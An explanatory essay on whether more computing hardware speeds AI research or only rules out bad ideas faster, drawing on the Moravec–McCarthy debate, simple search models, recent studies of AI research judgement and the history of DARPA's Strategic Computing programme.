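# Does more computing hardware speed up AI research, or only rule out bad ideas faster?

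## Two views of what faster machines do for AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the search for methods that let computers do things that people need intelligence to do. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers need computers both to run finished systems and to test ideas for building them, so the speed and price of hardware affect both activities. Some people hold that giving researchers and students cheap, powerful machines brings AGI closer. Others answer that extra hardware mostly lets people rule out more ideas that do not work, and that the ideas AGI still requires will have to come from somewhere else.

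### The exchange of 1976

Two researchers at Stanford University set out versions of both positions in May 1976. Hans Moravec was working on computer vision, which means getting machines to interpret camera images. His adviser, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of AI. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May, Moravec argued that AI was making poor progress because its computers were about a million times too weak.

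Moravec reached that figure in two ways. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as picking out edges, each on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He took off a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. The other estimate started from 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and also came out at about a million. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and Moravec expected prices to fall faster, so he thought a million dollars would buy the missing power within a decade.

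His main analogy was flight, which is very hard with a weak engine, though a strong enough engine will make even a roof shingle fly. He argued that engineers refine aerodynamics best once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He accused influential colleagues of "scientific snobbery" for wanting to find the laws of intelligence before building machines.

McCarthy replied with a short list of remarks dated 29 May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He wrote that the AI ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include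 the million-fold increase".

With that concession, McCarthy separated the question of running the finished program from the question of finding it. He thought a computer of 1976 could run the program, but allowed that Moravec might be right that a faster computer would help people find it sooner. Both can be true, and only the second concerns the speed of research.

McCarthy also attacked the weakest point of the flight analogy, though he did not mention flight. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which succeed by sheer quantity of calculation, already existed and lacked only a machine. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, so 10,000 operations a second come to 1,000 per picture. A PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, so it would need 160,000 seconds, a little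 under two days, to process one picture as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would cut the job to about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore have shown it working, slowly, on existing machines, but the field did not yet have such a method.

This is a good argument against the claim that the methods were known, but a much weaker one against the claim that slow machines delay the search for methods. Moravec gave the reason in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), a less technical version of his essay. He was trying to make a vehicle with a television camera find its way around obstacles. His program took several minutes per camera frame, and he often needed tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped, so one comparison took hours. Many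 promising ideas would have multiplied the calculation by 10 or 100 and turned the hours into days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try them. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet of travel, which needed very little new programming and which he thought was almost certain to help. At McCarthy's two days per picture, testing one change on thirty pictures would take about eight weeks, so a researcher could demonstrate a finished method but would have a hard time finding one.

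McCarthy kept to his view in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for general readers, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match people at a task, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He complained that chess programmers had put competition before science, as if geneticists had started racing fruit flies. On this view, fast hardware can even do some harm, because it lets people succeed at a task without learning what they hoped to learn from it.

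McCarthy thought the field lacked fundamental ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Beatriz Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version from 1978 in which he asked for five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three tenths of the budget of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both reports are second-hand, and the difference between them matters here because in the second he also asked for a very large budget.

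Moravec's ten-year forecast failed, and in the same recollection he described how he kept revising it. His plan had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain's power in about 2030, and he had raised his estimate of that power from one trillion operations a second to 100 trillion. The failure is weak evidence against his argument, though, because AI researchers had not received the computing power whose effects he was predicting. The computers they actually used hardly gained speed until about 1990.

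### What happens in an AI experiment

In Moravec's experiments, he changed a program, ran it on a series of images and checked whether the vehicle found its way better. Most AI now consists of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To experiment on them, a researcher typically starts from a baseline (the existing method that the new one has to beat), changes one thing in it, and trains both versions on the same data.

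During training, the machine takes a batch of examples, calculates the network's answers and measures how wrong they are. It then works out which way to shift each adjustable number to reduce the error, shifts them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch. It may repeat this many thousands of times, which accounts for most of the calculation. Afterwards the researcher scores both versions on examples that neither was trained on. A useless change can look good if the baseline was poorly tuned. Training also usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method score slightly differently, and a careful researcher repeats the comparison before trusting a small gain.

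The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be real improvements. A dead end is an idea or line of research that does not lead to a better system, however long people pursue it. One failed test does not prove that an idea is a dead end, because the researcher may have implemented it badly or tried it on too small a network.

Compute means computing work, which researchers usually measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. A team uses training compute for the final run that produces the finished model, and experimental compute to try out ideas. If a team makes 200 trial runs, each a hundredth of the size of the final run, its experimental compute is twice its training compute. With ten times the hardware, the team can make the final run much larger using its existing method, which will probably produce a better model. Or it can run 2,000 trials, which may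 turn up a better method but improve nothing until one of them succeeds.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, measured by how much less compute they need to reach the same performance. Suppose the best method one year needs 100 units of compute to score 90 per cent on a test, and the best method two years later needs 25. Methods have improved fourfold. If the price of a unit of compute has also halved, the cost of scoring 90 per cent has fallen eightfold, with a factor of four from methods and two from hardware. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone would have found the 25-unit method without the cheaper machines.

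### Three ways hardware could help

The most obvious benefit of faster machines is that known methods work better on them. Moravec noted that in March 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. The extra speed lets a program examine more positions without any new idea about chess. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says that extra hardware may also make entirely new tasks feasible, but that it does not know how much this matters.

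Faster machines also let each researcher run more experiments, which was Moravec's main argument. He expected researchers to compare rival schemes that had been too slow to run, and the results to suggest further improvements, some small and some revolutionary. He also expected the gains to compound, because better tools, such as programs that do algebra or turn readable code into fast code, would help people build the next tools. He thought the early results would be "inefficient kludges", but that this approach would still produce equally clever systems sooner than theory would.

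Finally, cheap hardware lets more people take part. *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), in the American magazine Mother Jones, put the computing power of a brain at about 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion operations a second. It predicted that software research would "skyrocket" once tens of thousands of researchers could afford such a machine, instead of the one or two hundred with gigantic budgets. A student with a capable machine can test an idea that no laboratory would pay for, and among many thousands of students a few may have ideas that established researchers would never consider. However, the same article called software "almost certainly the gating item", meaning the main limit on progress, and put true AI two or three decades away, well after the affordable machines.

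### Three forms of the doubt

The complaint that more hardware only produces more failures can mean several things, and they have very different consequences.

In its mildest form, the claim that faster machines only rule out bad ideas faster means that most ideas fail when tried, but ruling them out is useful. Anyone who holds this view accepts most of Moravec's point. If good ideas are somewhere on the list, a team that works through the list faster reaches them sooner. A low success rate means more trials are needed, but it doesn't make the work pointless.

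A stronger form holds that failures teach researchers little about where the good ideas lie. Each trial is then close to a blind guess, and the gain from speed depends on how many guesses the team would need. Moravec himself observed that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a blind search with a million times more computing power could still cover almost none of them. He answered that engineers avoid blind search by designing and testing small assemblies, keeping the ones that work and combining them into larger ones. This helps only if engineers can recognise a partial success, as they can with an aeroplane that flies badly. It is much less obvious that half of an intelligent program would perform noticeably better than none of it.

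McCarthy had a further doubt, that people might not think to try the idea the field needs. In a 1973 memorandum, *THE PRESENT SCIENTIFIC SITUATION IN ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, he blamed the slow progress of theory mainly on wrong ideas about method, which kept people from working on the right problems. He wanted them to settle what a program must know about the world before they settled how it should search for answers. He admitted that he had not convinced many others. If he was right, a faster machine would have let his colleagues test their ideas sooner without finding the one they needed.

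Running more experiments per researcher does not help with this problem as long as the list of ideas stays fixed. Moravec's best reply is that the list does not stay fixed, because an odd result can give someone an idea they would never have reached by reflection. Wider access might also help, since newcomers bring their own ideas, though students who learn from the same teachers and read the same papers may bring much the same ones.

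### What would count as evidence

Moravec offered one test of his view in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he described how the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. This pattern counts against McCarthy's claim that the old computers were fast enough. It does not show that hardware helps people discover anything, because known methods working better on bigger machines would also produce it. Evidence of that would be algorithmic progress speeding up where researchers have more experimental compute, while the number of researchers and the size of final runs stay about the same.

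The date a method appeared can also help show whether research was held back by hardware or by a lack of ideas. If a method appeared soon after the first affordable machine able to test it, researchers were probably waiting for the machine. If it would have run comfortably on computers from twenty years earlier, the idea was missing, as McCarthy supposed. Some cases partly support both views, because someone published an idea that no machine could run properly until decades later. Hardware was the obstacle in those cases, but the idea came without faster machines.

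The compute that a finished method needs can be a misleading measure of what it took to discover, since a method that runs on a laptop may have taken ten thousand failed runs to find. The record of those failures is better evidence. A hit rate that rises over a long series of trials suggests that researchers were learning from the failures. A falling rate may only mean that they made the easy improvements first. If the successful idea came from outside the line of work that the trials were exploring, the trials contributed little to it. The argument about students can be checked by looking at who made the discoveries and whether they could have afforded the necessary machine a few years earlier.

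## When faster testing speeds discovery, and when it only finds failures

In a 2018 online discussion of whether ideas or compute hold AI back, one participant imagined two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice struggles to think of promising ideas, but the ones she has usually work. Bob thinks of promising ideas easily, but few of them work. He expects more from faster machines because he makes most of his progress by ruling out bad ideas to get to the good ones.

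The participant added that Alice would see ideas as the limit because, with a textbook from the future, she could write the program and train it quickly. But the textbook would help Bob just as much, because he could look up which of his ideas to keep. Both of them lack knowledge, but only Bob can gain it by using computing time.

### How long a success takes

If a researcher runs r tests a year with a hit rate of p, finding one success takes 1/p tests on average, or 1/(pr) years. With a hit rate of 1 per cent and 100 tests a year, the average wait is one year. Ten times the hardware cuts the wait to about five weeks if the researcher has 1,000 ideas a year to test. With only 200 ideas a year, the wait falls to six months and four fifths of the machine's time goes unused.

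Alice might have two ideas a year and a hit rate of 50 per cent. She also waits a year on average, but she could already test both ideas on the old machine, so the new one saves her almost no time. In general, r in the formula should be the smaller of the number of tests the machine can run and the number of ideas the researcher can supply. Two fields can therefore progress at the same rate but respond quite differently to better hardware.

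Bob's premise has some support. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) observes that many promising AI ideas fail when implemented, and that implementing them is the only way to find out. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, now propose ideas quickly and cheaply, while training remains slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adopts an extreme version of Bob's view, treating experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It does so mainly because this assumption is plausible and keeps the model simple, so the forecast is not evidence that Bob is right.

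Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, doubts that ideas are plentiful. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said there were more AI companies than ideas, because the success of scaling up had led everyone to do the same thing. He and Bob could both be right, because a language model can suggest hundreds of variations on a known method in an afternoon without any of them being a new approach.

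### When a whole class of ideas may be barren

Bob's calculation assumes that some of his ideas are good. Suppose instead that he is testing one class of ideas, such as variations on a single kind of program, and thinks there is an equal chance that 1 per cent of them are good and that none are. Each idea he tests is certain to fail if none are good and has a 99 per cent chance of failing if 1 per cent are, so each failure is very slight evidence that none are good.

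Evidence against a class builds up slowly. The probability that a fertile class produces 100 failures in a row is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent. After 100 failures, the probability that the class is fertile is 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or about 27 per cent. After 300 failures, it is about 5 per cent.

At 100 tests a year, those 300 failures take three years, and with ten times the hardware they take under four months. The sceptics are right that the faster machine only finds these failures sooner, and the value of the extra speed depends on what Bob can do next. If he has a second, fertile class to test, he can expect a success after about four years on the slow machine or five months on the fast one. If he has no second class, and it takes ten years for somebody to think of one, the search takes about 14 years on the slow machine and about ten and a half on the fast one, so ten times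 the hardware shortens it by only a quarter.

McCarthy had this kind of worry in 1973. But Moravec would have expected results from the faster machine to suggest the new class. If they did so after five years instead of ten, the total would fall to less than five and a half years. Most of that saving would come from having the new idea earlier, and very little from testing it faster.

The number of failures Bob needs before he can rule out a class also depends on how rare he expects success to be. If only 0.1 per cent of tests succeed in a fertile class, then after 300 failures there is still a 43 per cent chance that the class is fertile. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 failed tests, or thirty years on the slow machine and three on the fast one. Hardly anyone would keep running failed tests for thirty years, so without the faster machine the question would probably go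 unanswered.

### The time researchers spend waiting

Machines do only part of the work in an experiment. Researchers also have to think of the change, write the code and interpret the results. Let s be the share of the research cycle that they spend waiting for the machine. A tenfold speed-up reduces that share to s/10 and leaves the rest, 1 − s, as it was, so the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

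1/((1 − s) + s/10).

The factor is 1.8 if waiting takes half the cycle and 5.3 if it takes nine tenths. Even an infinitely fast machine would raise these factors only to 2 and 10.

The share of working time spent waiting, s, varies with the idea. Moravec's ordinary comparisons took hours, so he may have spent about half of his working time waiting. For the ideas he gave up on, which would have taken days or weeks to test, s would have been close to 1. A survey of how long researchers wait for the experiments they run will understate the benefit of faster machines, because it leaves out the experiments they never started.

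Each speed-up also makes the next one less useful. If experiments run ten times faster, a researcher who used to spend nine tenths of each cycle waiting spends 47 per cent of the new, shorter cycle waiting. A second tenfold speed-up then makes the whole cycle only 1.7 times faster. The gain would last longer if researchers responded by running bigger experiments, and Sutskever thought that they do. In an email of July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that when runs take longer, people cannot keep all the details in their heads and find it hard to improve the method, and that they just use a bigger model when runs are shorter.

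If that is right, the waiting time stays about the same as hardware improves, but people can test a wider range of ideas in that time. Sutskever concluded that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. But he was making a case for money, and in the same email he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips that researchers use to train neural networks. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen.

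### Ten machines or one that is ten times faster

A laboratory can run ten times as many tests a year by using ten times as many machines or by making each test ten times faster. The two are equivalent in Bob's formula but often not in practice, because a researcher who needs one test's result to design the next cannot run both at once. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain in *TasteVal* that extra running time lets researchers learn from their results more often, whereas extra machines only let them try more things at once.

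A team could gain much more from the same number of trials by running them in successive rounds, each starting from the best result of the last. Suppose each round tests several variants of a program, their effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the gains from successive rounds add up. The best of ten variants lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A team that runs 100 trials in a single round therefore gains about 2.5 standard deviations, while a team that runs ten rounds of ten gains about 15. Real improvements would not add up so neatly, but the second team's gain could be much smaller and still exceed the first's.

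Sutskever made a similar claim in a June 2017 email, where he estimated that 95 per cent of progress comes from running big experiments quickly. He gave no calculation, so the figure is only an impression. He thought university laboratories had been able to compete with Google because Google's larger cluster only let it run more experiments. That had just changed, because engineers had learned to combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time.

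### Searchers who repeat each other's work

Experiments run in parallel can also duplicate one another. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) calculates the resulting loss in a small model. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers may open one box. Each searcher has a private clue that points to the right box 20 per cent of the time and otherwise to a random wrong one. The group's chance of finding the prize depends heavily on how the searchers choose.

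| How the searchers choose | Chance that the group finds the prize |
|---|---|
| They pool their clues, and a coordinator sends them to the eight likeliest boxes | 85.9% |
| Each follows a private clue | 83.2% |
| A coordinator ignores the clues and assigns eight different boxes | 50.0% |
| Each guesses blindly | 40.3% |
| They pool their clues, and all open the likeliest box | 38.3% |

Pooling the clues raises the accuracy of the best single guess from 20 to 38 per cent. But if everyone acts on that guess, they all open the same box and, as a group, do worse than people guessing blindly. Searchers who follow their private clues open about six different boxes on average.

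People who have read the same papers have the same clues about what to try, so giving machines to ten times as many students would probably test fewer than ten times as many distinct ideas. Chance alone would cause little duplication in a field with millions of possible ideas. *MACC* (2026) attributes duplication partly to incentives. Scientists who get credit for being first have a reason to withhold results, so others test the same hypotheses again. The paper predicts that large groups of AI agents will waste compute in the same way unless somebody coordinates them.

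A success also leads many researchers to search the same area. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) studies a treasure-hunting game in which several players search around the first find, although only two more treasures are available there. Giving the first finder protected rights would reduce this crowding, but the study concludes that protection substantially harms the follow-up search. Some repetition is still useful in research, because a single test can mislead and a second team may catch the mistake.

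Economists often model duplicated research with a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises research output to a power called the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, which is below 1 when parallel efforts overlap. If it were 0.5, ten times as much research would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

### Good ideas that fail a small test

Researchers save compute by trying ideas on small networks first, but a good idea may show no benefit at that size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from some innovations depends on scale, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes past algorithmic progress as largely biased toward large scales.

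Suppose that small tests detect only one good idea in twenty, while tests ten times as large detect them all. With ten times the hardware, Bob could run 1,000 small tests a year. At the usual hit rate of 1 per cent, ten of the ideas would be good, but he would notice one only every two years on average. If he used the same compute for 100 large tests, he would find an average of one good idea a year, twice as many.

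Weak tests also make it harder to judge a whole class of ideas. If Bob's tests miss 19 out of 20 good ideas, 300 failures should lower his estimate that the class is fertile only from 50 to 46 per cent. If he wrongly believes that his tests catch every good idea, he will lower it to 5 per cent and abandon a class that may well be fertile. Running the same small tests on a faster machine, he would make this mistake in four months instead of three years, whereas larger tests could prevent it.

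Sutskever thinks something like this happened in the 1990s. On the podcast he said that people then had pretty good ideas but could give only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how Sutskever's company would recognise the best of fifty ideas without the compute of its larger rivals, Sutskever replied that proving a new idea does not take the largest possible scale. Here too, his view suited his position. In 2017 he was asking for more hardware, and by 2025 he was running a company that had raised much less money than its competitors.

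### Judgement in place of trials

A researcher who can tell which ideas are worth testing needs fewer tests. Suppose Bob has 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and a machine that can test 100. If he chooses at random, he can expect to find one good idea. If he ranks them well enough to put five good ones in his first hundred, he finds five. He would need five times the hardware to expect five by choosing at random. Good judgement makes Bob's situation more like Alice's, but it saves her far fewer tests because she has so few ideas to choose between.

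Jaffe and Sherburn measured this kind of judgement as a saving in compute. They set eight AI research problems in which a human expert or an AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Each participant had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip made for AI work. To reach the same score, the best human attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model saved time on the same chip, so the result does not show that it could do as well with fewer chips in the same time.

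The compute advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of compute used, have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the advantage may be smaller in research where it takes months to tell good ideas from bad ones.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether models can judge ideas before seeing any results. They collected 288 ideas for eight data-science problems, measured how each idea changed the score, and asked five models to predict the change. The predictions of the best model, again Opus 5.5, shared about half of their variation with the actual results. If the effects follow a bell curve, choosing the idea it ranked highest would give about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured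 from the average idea. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which widened the range of outcomes and probably made the task easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help. Every model also underestimated the large changes, and the main purpose of a search is to find large improvements.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives less reason for confidence. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. Their first choices matched the experiment that AI auditors rated most valuable more often than a random pick would. But the study did not show that the rankings were better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down. Perhaps models tend to start with their best idea, in which case ranking the list afterwards adds little.

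*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* notes that people acquire judgement through experience, and suggests that language models can acquire it faster by reading large numbers of papers. Those papers report the results of earlier experiments, so running more experiments now may reduce the number that researchers need later. Bob's formula omits this effect because it keeps the hit rate fixed.

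### Research that is not a lottery

The formula also treats ideas as random draws, whereas researchers break problems into parts, as Moravec expected them to. Suppose a program has six parts, each of which could take ten forms, making a million possible programs. If a test can only show whether the whole program is correct, finding the right one takes half a million tests on average, or 5,000 years at 100 tests a year. With ten times the hardware, it still takes 500 years. If the researcher can test each part separately, 60 tests are enough, which takes about seven months on the original hardware and three weeks on the faster hardware.

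In this example, being able to recognise partial success speeds up the search hundreds of times more than the extra hardware does. This supports McCarthy's emphasis on understanding the problem. But researchers may need many trials to discover which parts they can test separately, and faster machines would speed up those trials.

The hit rate also changes as research goes on. Tadepalli points out that people can find each idea only once, and that researchers have already made some of the easiest gains in AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If the hit rate halved every year, Bob would have to double his number of tests every year to keep finding successes at the same pace. But one success can suggest several new ideas, some of which may be better than any on the original list.

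The participant who invented Alice and Bob leaned towards Alice's side because of how computing needs grow. If each further step in performance takes ten times as much computing, a machine 100 times as powerful gains only two steps. A method whose computing needs grow more slowly will eventually overtake the old one on any machine. This is a strong reason to look for better methods instead of running the old one on ever larger machines. But hardware could still speed up that search, because a machine 100 times as powerful might let researchers test the better method years earlier.

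## What AI researchers did with faster machines, 1960 to 2000

Between 1960 and 1990 the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of thousands, but the computers that ran AI programs barely got faster. Moravec's 1998 paper found that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) available throughout those thirty years. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper computers, and more of them. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a book chapter, gives rough prices for each period.

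| Period | Typical machine in an AI laboratory | Rough price | Speed in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | IBM 704 | up to $10 million | under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1994 | Personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 30 |
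| 1998 | Personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 500 |

Lack of money was the main reason AI researchers did not get the largest computers. Early AI programs disappointed the US government, which kept funding the research but stopped paying for those machines. Military funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and in the 1980s more groups had to share it. Stanford's laboratory got its 1.5-MIPS machine of the late 1970s as a gift from the manufacturer. Weapons laboratories, meanwhile, kept upgrading to new supercomputers, as Moravec noted in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

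By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that nobody needed a cheaper one. Laboratories kept paying about the same price for computers that were roughly twice as fast each year. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's graph, shows the rise continuing to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

Moravec thought the speed of available computers explained both the slow decades and the sudden advances after them. He estimated from thirty years of work on computer vision that a program needs about 1 MIPS to track a white line as the camera moves, 10 to follow a patch of grey shading and 100 to follow a road. In 1980 his camera-guided vehicle, the Stanford Cart, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the 1990s robots drove across countries with little help, and ordinary computers began to read text and recognise speech. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians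 had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years.

### How far the timing supports Moravec

Moravec's best evidence is that several different tasks became possible at about the same time. Reading print and driving a van have little in common, but both need a lot of calculation. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) independently supports his account of vision. It describes stereo vision, which judges distance by comparing two images, as requiring too much computation for robots before 1984.

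However, programmers across these fields did increasingly adopt one new idea, which was to let programs learn from examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Moravec argued that this change also depended on speed. Carefully hand-written programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS a program could weigh so many possibilities that people could no longer set all its numbers themselves. The first good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at about 100 MIPS.

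Learning was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Someone who compared learning with a hand-written program on a 1-MIPS machine would rightly have chosen the hand-written program at the time.

Methods also improved. In 1992 Moravec's laboratory found ways to build three-dimensional maps of a robot's surroundings with a hundredth of the computation. At one doubling a year, hardware would have taken almost seven years to match that gain. By 2000 the laboratory had both the more efficient method and a much faster computer, so we cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

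The economist Robin Hanson raised a harder problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and a standard computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year. A thousand researchers with standard computers would have enough power in year 20. If the funder kept only 125 of them and spent the savings on larger machines, they would have it in year 17. If the funder kept only ten, they would have it in year 14.

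But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". He was conceding that progress depends on how many people are trying things as well as on how fast their machines are.

The plateau offers some evidence about that trade-off. The table implies that computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and 1990. Even if AI laboratories had cut their spending on machines by nine tenths, they would have ended up with a thousand times as much total computing power, spread over many small computers. In the 1980s researchers got their own machines and no longer had to wait for a turn on a shared one. This is close to what advocates of cheap hardware for students recommend, but by Moravec's account it achieved little until each machine also became faster.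 His account is incomplete, though, because the 1980s also produced work on neural networks whose value became clear only later.

Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked convenient examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected computer speed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program. Moravec replied that they were mistaken about intelligence. He believed that most of it was unconscious and needed enormous computing power, but this was a conjecture that his graph could not confirm.

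### Lisp machines

AI researchers sometimes got special hardware, and those cases are a further test of whether better hardware speeds up research. Most wrote programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had created for handling symbols instead of numbers. The shared computers of the late 1970s could not address enough memory to run large Lisp programs well, so a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a computer around the language. Several companies then sold such machines for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

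The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, bought about a hundred Lisp machines for researchers from 1984 on, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's AI effort. The first thirty cost $2.76 million. DARPA expected the machines to speed up research and help laboratories share programs. It also got researchers to agree on a common version of the Lisp programming language.

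By early 1986 the researchers were asking for ordinary Sun workstations instead of Lisp machines, because the Suns ran Lisp well enough at a third or a quarter of the price. One of the Lisp machine companies failed in 1987, and the market leader, Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA had followed the researchers "blindly down a dead end", but they judge its spending on research tools as a whole almost entirely beneficial.

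The failure of Lisp machines is weak evidence about whether more computing power would have helped AI research. If a Sun workstation of about 1 MIPS could replace a Lisp machine, DARPA had mostly paid for memory and convenience rather than speed. Lisp machines were a dead end, but researchers could move to other computers without giving up their ideas.

### A vehicle that needed a trillion instructions a second

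The purchases were part of Strategic Computing, a programme on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, described slow hardware as a severe obstacle to robot vision. One university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. To move at walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times as fast.

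DARPA wanted a vehicle that could navigate by itself at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads and across country. It estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and a trillion for its long-range goals. The most powerful conventional computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million. A trillion a second is a million times 1 MIPS, about the same factor that Moravec reached in 1976.

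Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled fibreglass box with a camera on top. In May 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre in just under 18 minutes. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic dustbins.

The vehicle had many problems that these results did not show. It had difficulty with shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and the low autumn sun. The first program for finding the road worked in the laboratory but failed outdoors. The second assumed that the ground was flat, and the third could handle hills but not bends. A fourth could handle both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so the engineers were limited first by their methods and then by computing power.

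They also had little time to look for other methods. In the two months before a demonstration in June 1986, they ran more than 400 tests, nearly all to make the existing system reliable enough to show. Roland and Shiman report that the fear of failing in public kept them from trying riskier methods that universities were developing. Faster computers would have let them run more tests, but probably of the same kind.

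DARPA had started developing the vehicle and its new parallel computers at the same time, so the vehicle had to begin with an image processor and a few boards much like those in personal computers. The first of the new computers reached the project in the summer of 1987, and DARPA gave up developing the vehicle that autumn. Nobody ever ran the planned experiment of using advanced vision programs on hardware of the estimated power. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. The methods, the hardware or both may not have been ready.

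Carnegie Mellon University, which had built its own test van within the programme, continued to develop self-driving vehicles. One of its later vehicles reached 100 kilometres an hour on the highway using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had largely disregarded. Another, a staff member's Honda, used a notebook computer. Moravec put the power needed for following roads at 100 MIPS, between a hundredth and a thousandth of DARPA's estimate, though DARPA also wanted its vehicle to recognise landmarks and cross open country. Still, the planners had underestimated what a better method could do with a modest computer, although even that computer was faster than any DARPA could have put in a vehicle in 1983.

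Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were the programme's other big disappointment. DARPA wanted general-purpose software that developers could adapt to any subject, but its contractors could not get the parts to work together. Some specialised planning systems succeeded, including one that helped the US military organise transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA had already noted in its plan that the slowest step in building an expert system was getting the expert to put their knowledge into words. Faster computers could not speed up that step, so Hanson was probably right about this part of AI.

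### Power that researchers could not use

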